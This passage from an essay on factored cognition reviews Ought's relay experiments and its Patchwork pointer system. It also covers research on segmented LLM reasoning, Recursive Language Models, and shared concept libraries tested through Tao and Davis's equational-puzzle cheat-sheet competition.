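Between September and November 2018, Ought tried such a chain with real people. A programmer had proposed the idea as a game, using problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He was 75% confident he could solve it alone in five hours, and wondered how much longer a team would need if each member had ten minutes. Before anyone had played, another researcher predicted it would take more than fifty times as long, or at least 1,500 players. He thought even a copy of himself who knew the answer would find it hard to explain to a copy who didn't.

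The experiment used problems that Ought thought a player could solve alone in 20 to 90 minutes. One problem was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem. After ten minutes, she passed her code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could check.

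103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. People working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40. This comparison is rough because the solo times are estimates and most relays stopped before anyone found an answer. Only 25 relays had more than five players, and the average problem got about seven turns.

Some relays went well. In three attempts at a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Thirteen attempts at another problem ended with an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Their program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit. The players made substantial progress, but the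 mistake was still there at the end. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program in ten minutes.

The players developed habits to make reading quicker. They labelled their notes in square brackets or crossed them out, so later players could see what to skip. When the document for a problem about prime numbers became messy, several players spent their turns tidying it and listing what to do next.

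One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. On a few problems, reading the problem and what others had tried took his whole ten minutes. He felt he had made the most progress when someone had left a specific job. For instance, one problem needed a fast primality test, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Factored cognition requires self-contained subtasks like this one, but an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test.

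### How much the relay shows

Ought called the experiment exploratory and drew only a weak conclusion, that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at this kind of problem. Most of the volunteers worked on only a few problems, and experienced players might have found better ways to divide the work. The organiser couldn't tell how much the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software contributed to the poor results. The experiment also tested a chain rather than a tree, so each player inherited the whole project instead of one separate question.

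A critic of factored cognition heard a bleaker account from another participant, who said that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, and that the notes were mostly useless. Eventually someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in one turn. The critic thought anyone who had worked in a company would have expected this, since companies have strong incentives to divide up thinking well but still do it badly. His account is second-hand, and it doesn't fit the Prize Strings relays. But if it is right about even some of the solved problems, passing notes achieved less than the four successes suggest.

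Defenders of HCH reply that companies are a poor model for it. Economists usually attribute the inefficiencies of firms to the different interests of the people in them, and copies of one person would all want the same thing. The critic answers that he has seen plenty of coordination problems in companies of about twenty people who shared a goal. Ought's relay does little to settle this, because its players had trouble even though they had no reason to hinder each other.

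Another reply, which applies more directly to the relay, is that a system of copies uses the same model at every node. Designing an elaborate note-taking method therefore takes the same effort whether ten nodes follow it or ten million, whereas a company has to train every employee. The critic accepted this point but thought that people should test such methods on humans first. Ought's players mostly had to invent their methods during their ten minutes. One reader suggested that every few turns a player should only reorganise the notes, and the participants had written this strategy into at least one document. If every fourth player did this, the chain would lose a quarter of its turns, which is a small loss if it would otherwise stop.

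### What to put in the notes

Notes that explain why something works don't always help the next person. Maxime Derex and colleagues, who study how technology improves as people pass it on, tested this by having people work on a wheel one after another, each passing only limited information to the next. The wheels got better even though the people didn't understand why. Passing on a theory could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that it led people to stop experimenting too early.

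A player with ten minutes might therefore learn more from a list of what others tried, and how it turned out, than from their explanations. But anyone can test whether a change has improved a wheel, while someone halfway through a proof often can't tell whether the last step helped and needs to know what it was for. Yudkowsky would also be unhappy with progress made without understanding, since he wanted the agents to understand what they were inventing.

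Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that notes can replace practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and the next student gets written notes on what went wrong. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He uses the example to describe language models, whose weights don't change as people use them.

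The best reply is that a chain can succeed without turning its latest member into a saxophonist. If every student could already play a few bars, each could record a different part of a long piece, and together they would make a complete recording that none of them could play through. A program or a proof can grow in the same way, as long as each person has the skill her part requires. So Patel's argument, like the worry about tacit knowledge, applies only where the work needs a skill that H lacks, as mastering a new field probably does.

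### Language models that reason in segments

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the total computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones grows with the square of the length. To reduce this computation, researchers have split the reasoning into segments and passed only a small state from each segment to the next. Their experiments test a chain of short-context reasoners under much tighter control than Ought's did.

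Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, let a small model write up to 8,000 tokens, about twenty textbook pages. They then deleted everything except the question, the first hundred tokens and the last 4,000. The model continued from there for up to 4,000 more tokens before the next deletion. Over five segments, it could write 24,000 tokens of reasoning. They trained it on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. For comparison, they trained the same model in the ordinary way, with one context of 24,000 tokens.

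The segmented model did better on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and about as well or slightly better on science and programming questions. When both models could continue past 24,000 tokens, the segmented one kept improving up to 128,000, while the other levelled off. The carried state never gets longer, so the effort of getting oriented can't grow as it did in Ought's relay. But the model loses any earlier result that it doesn't repeat in time.

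In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used written summaries instead. They took long worked solutions to mathematics problems, cut them into segments of up to 4,000 tokens, and had another model summarise the progress so far at each break. Then they trained models on the result. When a trained model solves a new problem, each segment starts with only the question and the latest summary, and ends with either a new summary or an answer.

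The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The Qwen model was trained to work in segments, but the R1-Distill models were not.

| Model | Carried state | AIME, one context | AIME, segments | GPQA, one context | GPQA, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (Aghajohari and colleagues) | Last part of the text | 29.3 | 37.2 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
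| R1-Distill 7B (Aghajohari and colleagues) | Last part of the text | 54.4 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| R1-Distill 14B (Aghajohari and colleagues) | Last part of the text | 68.9 | 71.8 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (Yan and colleagues) | Summary | 32.9 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 53.0 |

Forgetting may have helped partly because the segmented models could reason for longer. Yan and colleagues stopped the one-context Qwen model at 32,000 tokens, but allowed the segmented one up to ten segments of 8,000. The Qwen model was also built for contexts of only 4,000 tokens, so it may have handled a single long text badly. Larger models gained less from summaries. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the 14B and 32B models lost 0.8 and 0.5 points, although repeated training runs varied by more than that.

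These models also had an advantage over Yudkowsky's agents, because their weights already held the mathematics that a school contest requires. Summaries only had to contain the previous segment's findings, without an explanation of the algebra behind them. These results are therefore evidence that models can continue long reasoning after interruptions, but not that a chain can master a new field. Agents that work on large software projects pass on much more, but they too have usually already been trained on the programming language.

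Scores depended on the quality of the notes. When each summary covered only the latest segment instead of all the work so far, a 1.5B Qwen model's score on AIME fell from 26.0% to 19.5%, still above the 16.0% it got with one context. Asking a model to work from summaries without training it to do so gave mixed results. An R1-Distill model that wrote its own summaries rose from 24.8% to 26.9% on AIME but fell from 34.7% to 26.8% on GPQA. Yan and colleagues think it lost important information between segments because it had not been trained to work this way.

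Reinforcement learning can provide that practice, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, showed by training a model to decide when to summarise and what to keep. A wrong final answer earns nothing. A right one earns

1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

where n is the number of segments the model used and φ is the most it may use. Every segment receives the same reward, so an early summary gets credit if it leads to a correct answer several segments later. They report that this raised a 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 21%, which was 9% more than ordinary reinforcement learning with one long context achieved. A model can thus learn a method of taking notes from thousands of relays, whereas most of Ought's volunteers played only a few.

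Even so, a carried state can be too small. With segments of 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget. Qwen3, a larger model built for much longer contexts, did worse on mathematics and programming as Aghajohari and colleagues reduced what it could carry over. They also tried to break their method with crosswords, because a solver has to keep track of every word already in the grid. On 7 × 7 puzzles, two large models did about as well in segments as in one context. On 14 × 14 puzzles they did worse, because words already found could be lost at the next deletion. A person would leave the words in the grid and look back at them when needed.

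## Pointers, workspaces and lazy evaluation

Each newcomer in a chain may have to read all the notes, whereas a crossword solver looks back only at the part of the grid she needs. To avoid this, we can store the material and give each person pointers to it. She can pass the pointers on unread or open them one at a time. Someone with fifteen minutes could then work on a whole book while reading only a few pages.

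Christiano described a scheme of this kind called meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A tree of messages can hold any amount of material, but an agent sees only the few messages it has opened. Nobody can change a message, so an agent sorting a list makes a new list and returns a pointer to it. The old pointer still leads to the old list, so the agent doesn't need to know who else is using it.

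Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, explained the need for pointers in talks in spring 2018. Without them, you can't ask a helper why the hero of a novel crashed his car, because the novel won't fit in the question, and you can't delegate writing a long essay, because the essay won't fit in the answer.

### How Patchwork works

Ought built two prototypes that year. According to Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), one was Mosaic, a web app for creating and editing trees of questions with pointers, which had no automation. Ought's *Patchwork* is a text-only program that does automate repeated work. It shows a person one page at a time, called a context, with four fields:

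- a pointer to the predecessor workspace, an earlier state of the same work
- the question she has to answer
- a scratchpad for notes
- the subquestions that people at this node have asked so far

She can read the question, the scratchpad and the subquestions. The answers to the subquestions and the workspaces where helpers produced them are locked. She sees only a short name for each, such as a1 for the first answer and w1 for its workspace.

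She then takes one of four actions: *ask* a new subquestion, *scratch* (replace the text on the scratchpad), *unlock* a pointer, or *reply* to the question, which finishes the work at that node. Unless she replies, the program makes a successor context. After an unlock, the successor shows what was behind the pointer. If the pointer leads to an answer that a helper is still working on, the successor waits until the answer is ready. A different person can handle each context, so a single node may involve a dozen people who each take one action.

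### Finding a contradiction in a biography

Suppose an editor wants to know whether chapters 3 and 17 of a biography contradict each other (the book is invented). Each chapter has twenty pages of 400 words, so reading both would take more than an hour. The program stores each chapter as a list of pointers to its pages, and the editor's question contains only the pointers c3 and c17. The top node might go through five contexts:

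| Context | What the person can read | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, with c3 and c17 locked | Asks "Which statements in c3 say where someone was at a certain time?" |
| 2 | The question and one subquestion, with a1 locked | Asks "Which statements in a1 does c17 contradict?" |
| 3 | The question and two subquestions, with a1 and a2 locked | Asks "What is the clearest contradiction in a2, and on which pages?" |
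| 4 | The question and three subquestions, with all three answers locked | Unlocks a3 |
| 5 | The same, but with a3 readable | Replies with the contradiction |

The second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, and the third on the answer to the second. But the people in contexts 2 and 3 don't read the answers they use, and those answers may not exist yet. Nobody at the top node has to wait for someone to unlock a3. This is lazy evaluation, which means computing or reading something only when a step needs its content. The person in context 5 learns from two sentences about the book that Clara spent all of 1909 in Oslo according to page 41 but married in Paris that June according to page 290.

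Most of the work happens further down. The helper who gets the first subquestion unlocks c3, finds twenty locked pages and asks a separate helper about each one. Each of those helpers reads her page in under two minutes and lists the statements she finds. The chapter helper can reply with pointers to the twenty lists without reading them, so her answer may be longer than anything she could have read or written.

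The second subquestion is harder. If each page contains three such statements, each chapter has sixty, and there are 3,600 pairs to compare. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) measure a task's difficulty by how fast the number of checks it requires grows with the amount of text. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, but finding every contradiction between them may take 4,950. A helper could save work by comparing only statements about the same person. But she would miss the contradiction about Clara if page 290 calls Clara "the younger Miss Holm" and whoever read that page didn't know who that was.

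Other contradictions could not be found because the person in context 1 asked only about times and places. For example, chapter 3 may say that Clara hated music, and chapter 17 that she played the piano every evening, but nobody listed those statements.

### Reusing what someone did before

Ought assumes that the person is a pure function from contexts to actions, meaning that she would always take the same action in the same context. Real people are less consistent, but the assumption lets Patchwork save human work by caching. The program stores each context with the action someone took in it, and repeats that action, mistaken or not, whenever the same context comes up again.

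Locked pointers make contexts repeat more often. Suppose someone goes through a list by asking one helper about the first item and another about the rest. If the items are locked, her page looks the same whether the rest contains five items or five thousand, so one stored action can work for both. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes an extreme case in which people used a later program, Affable, to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After they had worked through two small expressions, stored actions could evaluate every other expression without human help, including one that calculated powers.

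The lambda calculus has only a few rules, and two examples were enough to cover them. But the pages of a biography all differ, so exact caching would save people little reading time. To save more, the program would have to predict what a person would do in a context nobody has seen.

### Checking the work, and what Patchwork lacks

If the person in context 5 doubts that Clara was in two places at once, they can unlock w2, the workspace behind the second answer, to see which subquestions the helper asked, and follow the pointers down to the pages. Or they can leave w2 locked and ask a new helper whether it contains a mistake. Ought calls this ability to inspect earlier work reflection. In weak HCH, they could only ask the question again.

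Patchwork has what Ought calls a weak form of reflection. Each workspace links to its predecessor, so a reader can compare the two and work out some of the actions. But unlocking a pointer changes only what a person sees and isn't recorded in the workspace, so a checker can't tell whether the helper opened page 290 or relied on someone else's list. To fix this, Ought thought it would probably have to store the history of contexts and make it available through a pointer.

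Patchwork also has no budgets. In Christiano's scheme, an agent might start with a billion operations and use one each time it looks at something or sends a message. It must give part of its budget to any helper it asks, and the helper can return what it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left has to reply at once. Without a limit, stored actions could trigger one another forever, so Patchwork has to check for loops. But budgets would make caching less useful, since two otherwise identical contexts would differ if one had 900 operations left and the other 950. Ought suggested rounding the number to the nearest power of ten or hiding it behind a pointer.

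With lazy evaluation, other people may use a1 in their own questions before it turns out to be "I can't answer that question", and Patchwork has no way to mark it as a failure. Nor can anyone edit a badly worded question after helpers have done a lot of work on it. The person who asked it has to ask a new one, perhaps with a pointer to the old work so that the new helpers can reuse some of it. Ought thought Patchwork's design was probably not powerful enough for a complete HCH system.

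### Recursive Language Models

Language models can now use a similar method. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of feeding it to the model. They tell the model how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access parts of it. The model then writes code that can search the prompt, print a passage or call the model again on one. If the code prints a lot, the model sees only the beginning of the output. It can keep other results in variables without reading them, and return one of those variables as its answer.

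A variable's name works like a locked pointer, and printing the variable is like unlocking it. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which describes a memory system for coding agents, makes the same distinction between an agent's "accessed" state, which is in its context window, and its "accessible" state, which it can reach only through tools. Unlike in Patchwork, the main model retains its earlier code and what that code printed. It can also put a question inside a loop, so a few lines of code can send thousands of questions to helpers. At depth 0 there are no helpers. At depth 1, the standard version, the helpers are ordinary model calls, and at greater depths they can call helpers of their own.

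Zhang and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the helper. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a codebase. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers depend on several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify almost every entry in a long list and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per question in US cents.

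| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 (13¢) | 58.0 (18¢) | 62.0 (11¢) | 58.0 (15¢) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 (44¢) | 91.3 (99¢) | 92.0 (51¢) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 (14¢) | 36.0 (37¢) | 56.0 (43¢) | 58.0 (51¢) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 (16¢) | 43.9 (69¢) | 58.0 (33¢) | 76.0 (39¢) |

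GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Storing them outside the window accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and helpers added only about three points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file, scored slightly higher still, at 94.0. Helpers made more difference on OOLONG, where the model has to judge nearly every entry. Without helpers, models tended to search for keywords instead.

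Reading selectively also saved money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that just having GPT-5-mini read all the BrowseComp-Plus documents would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, compared with an average of $0.99 at depth 1. But costs varied widely, and a run that went badly could cost several times the average.

Results in later studies were mixed. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the tasks. With GPT-5, removing the helpers raised the score on CodeQA from 59.5 to 65.2 and on BrowseComp-Plus from 86.0 to 89.7, but lowered it on OOLONG from 53.0 to 50.5. With Qwen3-Coder, the helpers improved all three scores. The method often did worse than the model alone on texts that fit in the model's window, and it was weaker on tasks that required broad understanding.

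Alizadeh and colleagues then had the model write eight programs for each question. They kept the programs that gave the most common answer and chose the one that best combined high stated confidence with short reasoning. This raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 37.1 to 59.7. Part of the gain may have come from filtering out careless mistakes. But all eight programs could reach the same documents, so the results depended heavily on how each program used them.

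*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a smaller replication, found that depth 1 raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG from 0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6 to 60.0. Both did worse at depth 2. DeepSeek's average time to find a hidden phrase rose from 3.6 seconds when it worked alone to 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang ran each test only once, on twenty questions, and DeepSeek scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" in a text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.

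Some of these failures may come from a lack of practice. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model with 27 billion parameters on about 9,500 examples of this way of working. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5. It used helpers in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns. In another test, the model had to solve four problems in a row, and each right answer unlocked the next. It solved all four in 55.2% of cases. Advising the model to pass the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself reduced this rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

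However, the trained model learned how to divide the work from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had looked at sample tasks from the same benchmarks and worked out a plan for each kind. The training examples followed those plans. Even so, the trained model scored only 39.8 on a set of tasks that included finding contradictions in a million tokens of text.

### Opening the right pointer and understanding what it holds

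Pointers let agents pass material around without carrying it, but someone still has to understand it. Yudkowsky's agents could pass each other a pointer to the Hessian, and one could ask a helper to multiply the Hessian by a direction without knowing what either was. But eventually an agent has to decide what to do with the product, and reading the definition behind the pointer won't teach it enough to do that. The definition could point to simpler concepts, as an entry in a concept library would, but the agent would need time to learn each of those too.

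Language models can also fail to learn from material they have already opened. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote 500 texts containing rules, procedures and other knowledge that models had not seen in training, and set tasks that depended on them. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models may well do better, but pointers would not have solved the problem, because the models already had the texts in their contexts.

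Stuhlmüller said in his talks that a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is particularly hard for factored cognition, because an ordinary reader would have solved many easier problems before reaching it. People with fifteen minutes each might instead turn the relevant parts of the book into nested pointers that spell out what each statement means, and then ask whether one statement implies another. He said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to do this.

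Someone also has to know which pointer to open. A chess master's training brings the right patterns to mind when he sees the board, but in Patchwork a person has to decide which answer to unlock by reading the subquestion next to each one. If a subquestion uses a term she doesn't understand, she can't tell whether its answer would help.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on guidance when they tested Recursive Language Models on problems made of many connected steps. GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% of the mathematics problems by itself but only 5.6% as a Recursive Language Model. With hints on how to break the problems up, it solved 32.0%.

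Harth thinks that strong HCH fixes only one of HCH's weaknesses, the helpers' lack of context. A node can point a new helper to another node that has already studied part of the problem. But the helper still has no time to learn new skills, and only a few chances to use one answer to decide what to ask next.

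## Writing a field's concepts into a shared library

A concept library is a shared, indexed store of written concepts, like a textbook adapted to reasoners with short contexts. Each reasoner looks up only the concepts its current step requires. Reasoners also add entries as they work, so later ones don't have to rediscover the same concepts. If this works, the group can accumulate concepts even though no individual reasoner does.

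### How to write an entry

Suppose some helpers are solving puzzles about an unknown operation, ◇, that combines two things into one. Each puzzle gives a law that the operation obeys and asks whether another law must also hold. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program for such puzzles and gives this example: if x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ w) = x for all values of the letters, is ((a ◇ b) ◇ c) ◇ d always equal to a?

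A helper might start by choosing w = (p ◇ q) ◇ r. Then (y ◇ z) ◇ w equals y ◇ z by the law, so the law reduces to x ◇ (y ◇ z) = x. If she then chooses z = u ◇ v, it reduces to x ◇ y = x. The operation always returns its left input, so the answer is yes.

The helper will forget this as soon as her episode ends. But if someone reading the records notices that the same result keeps coming up, she can give it a name and write an entry:

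> Left projection is the law a ◇ b = a for all a and b. Every expression then equals its leftmost letter, so an equation holds exactly when both sides start with the same letter. For example, (a ◇ b) ◇ c = a ◇ d holds, but a ◇ b = b ◇ a does not. If both sides of your target start with the same letter, one approach is to prove left projection from the law you were given, but it can't be assumed without proof.

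Kissas's program uses left projection in much the same way. It checks whether the leftmost letters agree and, if they do, tries to prove the projection law. If it succeeds, the target follows immediately, which can save a much longer chain of steps.

The last sentence of the entry matters because a reader in a hurry may use the concept where it doesn't apply. Someone who needs left projection probably doesn't know the term, so the index must let her find the entry from what she can see, such as two sides that start with the same letter. Inconsistent notation can also cause problems. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes another program for these puzzles, which at one stage failed because the operation could appear as either a diamond or an asterisk and the program did not treat the two consistently.

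The writer can't judge whether her entry is clear, because she already knows what it means. She needs to give it to someone who doesn't, along with a new puzzle, and see what goes wrong. Like the laser builders whom Collins studied, she may have left out a detail because she didn't know it mattered. A textbook author soon runs out of colleagues who haven't read the chapter, but short-context reasoners forget, so a group of them can test every draft on a reader who is new to the subject.

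### What an entry saves

Suppose an explanation is L words long, its name is m words long, and people need it k times. Writing it out once and using the name afterwards saves

k(L − m) − L

words. A 200-word explanation with a two-word name saves 1,780 words if people use it ten times. If they use it only once, it costs two words more than writing the explanation where they need it. By this measure, almost anything that comes up twice deserves an entry.

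But the formula counts the words people write, not the words they read. A mathematician who uses left projection ten times reads the entry once and remembers it. Ten short-context reasoners who each use it once must each read the entry, for a total of 2,020 words, slightly more than if someone had put the explanation in every question. The library therefore saves reading only if some of its users can work from the name alone, or from something much shorter than the full explanation.

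### Ninety-seven minutes for one concept

The difficulty grows when concepts depend on each other. Suppose each 200-word entry relies on three others, each of those relies on three more, and so on to a depth of four. Then understanding one concept requires reading 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 entries, or 24,200 words, which takes about 97 minutes at 250 words a minute. A helper with fifteen minutes could read eighteen entries and would have no time left to think.

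This is the worst case for those numbers, since concepts in a real field share many foundations. But even if only 40 of the 121 entries were distinct, reading them would take 32 minutes, and the next helper would have to read them all again.

Programmers get around this by using functions without reading the code inside them. To sort a list, a programmer calls a sorting function and needs to know only what it does and what input it accepts. A library entry can likewise state how a concept behaves and hide how it is built. The entry for the product of the Hessian and a direction might read: "Given a direction, this function returns how the slope changes as you move that way. It takes about as long as calculating the slope twice." A helper can read this in a few seconds and use the function without learning what a second derivative is.

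The reader still has to understand the words in the entry. A reader who knows only arithmetic would have to look up "slope", and then "function" and "graph" if that entry mentions them. Hiding the construction reduces these lookups only where someone can describe the behaviour in terms the reader already knows.

Hiding how the function is built also makes its failures hard to diagnose. The function approximates the product by taking a small step in the chosen direction. If the step is too large, the approximation is poor, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the result. A helper who knows only what the function is for won't know why the answer is bad. The writer can add a warning, but only about failures she has foreseen.

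A more serious problem is that inventors often need to know how a concept is constructed. Nobody could have found the shortcut behind Hessian-free optimization without knowing how the Hessian relates to the gradient, which a short entry would leave out. So short entries help people use a field's concepts much more than they help them invent new ones, as Yudkowsky's challenge required.

### A cheat sheet for 22 million results

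In March 2026, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Damek Davis started a competition that tested how much of a field a short text can convey, using the same kind of puzzle about an unknown operation. According to the launch post on Tao's blog, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (What's new, 2026), an earlier collaboration, the Equational Theories Project, had settled more than 22 million of these puzzles with computer-checked proofs. Competitors had to write a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes to help cheap language models answer "true" or "false". Tao compared it to the sheet of paper a student may take into an exam.

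There were more than 2,000 results for every character on the sheet, so competitors had to convey methods rather than list results. Without help, the cheap models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Tao reported that a suitable prompt could raise this to about 55–60%. Honda, Murakami and Zhang's *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), in which a model writes the cheat sheet, partly inspired the competition. Tao and Davis instead let anyone write one, and more than a thousand people took part.

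One competitor, Debtirtha Saha, describes his sheet in *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*. The sheet lists nine operations, including left projection, with a quick way to check whether each one obeys a given law. For left projection, the model compares the leftmost letters of the law's two sides, and for another operation it counts how often each letter appears. If any of the nine obeys the first law but breaks the second, the first doesn't imply the second, and the model should answer "false". For example, left projection obeys x ◇ x = x but breaks x ◇ y = y ◇ x. If none of the nine is a counterexample, the model should answer "true".

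Saha's sheet came 85th out of 1,061, with an average accuracy of 57.7% across three models and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Normal | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.8 | 74.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0 | 56.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0 | 51.0 | 65.8 |

Saha also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true implications a model found with the share of its "true" answers that were correct. On the extra-hard puzzles, GPT-OSS had an F1 score of 66.4% and an accuracy of 49.7%, which is what a model would get by answering "true" every time. Apparently none of the nine operations gave it a counterexample it could use, so it answered "true" by default.

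Gemma had a different problem. Its F1 score on the normal puzzles was only 13.3%, which suggests that it nearly always answered "false", probably because it was finding counterexamples that didn't exist. Saha instead thinks it was too literal in following the instruction to answer "true" when in doubt. But he saw a smaller model find a false counterexample when he tried the sheet at home. It misapplied a rule about how deeply the brackets were nested, and so wrongly decided that one of the nine operations obeyed the first law. A library can therefore fail because it lacks an entry the reader needs, or because the reader makes mistakes with the entries that are there.

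### A ceiling on what the sheet can teach

In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) reports a limit on what such sheets can achieve. Over five weeks, he tried more than 40 prompts, mostly on GPT-OSS. With no sheet, the model solved 59.75% of 400 hard puzzles. A sheet with tables of small counterexamples raised this to 71.8%. His best version, which first asked the model to check for a simple pattern that makes the answer "true", reached 79.25%. He concluded that accuracy levels off at around 71–79%, though he presents this as an observation, not a theoretical limit.

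The organisers' own test gave a different ranking. The model got 56.3% without a sheet, 65.3% with the tables and 55.5% with the version that had previously scored highest. These figures come from only 20 puzzles, so they may be partly luck. Cázares thinks his extra check suited the puzzles he had practised on and led the model to answer "true" too early on others.

Longer sheets were not better. On a sample of 50 puzzles, his longest sheet, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54%, while a 289-byte hint scored 62%. A 4,306-byte sheet made Llama answer "false" to every puzzle. He also wrote four sheets that gave the model a mathematical framework to reason with, and three of them did worse than no sheet. The model used the framework to build plausible arguments for "true", even when a small counterexample existed. He concludes that a prompt cannot teach a model mathematics it does not know.

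That conclusion seems too broad for experiments on one kind of puzzle with fairly weak models. The sheet also differed from a concept library because the model had to read all of it every time. When Cázares merged a sheet good at spotting true implications with one good at spotting false ones, the merged sheet was about average at both. He thinks the two sets of instructions interfered with each other, and suggests having an outside program choose a specialised sheet for each puzzle. A library's index would do the same for its entries. His results are evidence against making a model read everything at once, but they don't show how well it would do with only the relevant entry.

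Other competitors' scores show how easily a sheet can fit a particular set of puzzles. One sheet scored 99.0% on one hard set and 56.3% on another. A second, which its author had labelled "overfitted", scored 51.0% and 81.3% on the same two sets. A third contained no algebra. It had the model count variables and brackets and follow rules based on the counts, and it scored 80.0% on the first set and 59.0% on the second. Of the 13 sheets that Cázares compared, one did fairly well on both sets, scoring 83.0% and 70.8%.

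A library that one model writes for another can have the same fault. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) discusses the top system on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. A strong model wrote a library of helper functions, and a lighter model used it to score 89.95% on the hard tasks. But the system's developers had tested the functions against the correct answers and taken warnings about common mistakes from the test data, so the score doesn't show that the library would help with tasks its author had never seen.

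By June, the first stage of Tao and Davis's competition was over. Tao (2026) wrote in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge* that several sheets could guess the answers to "reasonable accuracy". A reasonably accurate guess is not much use to someone who wants to build on the results. If each step in an argument is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, a ten-step argument has about an 11% chance of being right throughout.

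### Entries that a computer can run

In the second stage, each competitor submitted a Python program of up to 500 kilobytes, according to the rules in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* by SAIR, the foundation that hosts the competition. In the main version, the program had up to an hour for each puzzle. Every answer needed a proof or a counterexample that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept.

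Kissas's program, which is about 175 kilobytes, solved 199 of the 200 puzzles in the official main evaluation and came sixth. Ma and colleagues' program solved all 1,889 puzzles in the public sets without using a language model, but they make no claim about the puzzles the organisers held back.

The programs had more space and time than the cheat sheets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turning text into code. But it shows that people can write down enough about this field to answer nearly all the questions if a computer carries out the instructions. A computer counts the brackets correctly, and adding another method doesn't make it misapply the others.

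Ma and colleagues' program also shows how much one well-chosen entry can do. For one puzzle, it searched for an eight-element counterexample for 120 seconds and found nothing. The search took 0.3 seconds once the program could work out that no value may repeat within a row or column of the operation's table. Its usual methods also failed on twelve puzzles that shared a law, and extra search time didn't reliably help. The team stored one nine-element table, which provided the counterexample for all twelve. As with any library entry, they had noticed a recurring problem, found a solution and recorded when to use it.

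An agent with fifteen minutes could call such a program as easily as a calculator and get an answer with a proof attached. This makes the library far more useful, but using it doesn't teach the agent the concepts inside. Yudkowsky would presumably say that she is closer to the dog at the Turing machine than to a mathematician. That is a little unfair, since she knows what she asked and why she wanted the answer, and she can rely on Lean to catch mistakes. But she couldn't improve the program without learning how it works.

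In both cases, people also supplied the important ideas beforehand. They drew on established methods for proving equations, some of them decades old, and the programs accumulated little new knowledge as they went from puzzle to puzzle. Ma and colleagues' program clears its stored results before each new puzzle. Kissas's program can reuse a result within one search method, but the next method usually starts again from the original law.

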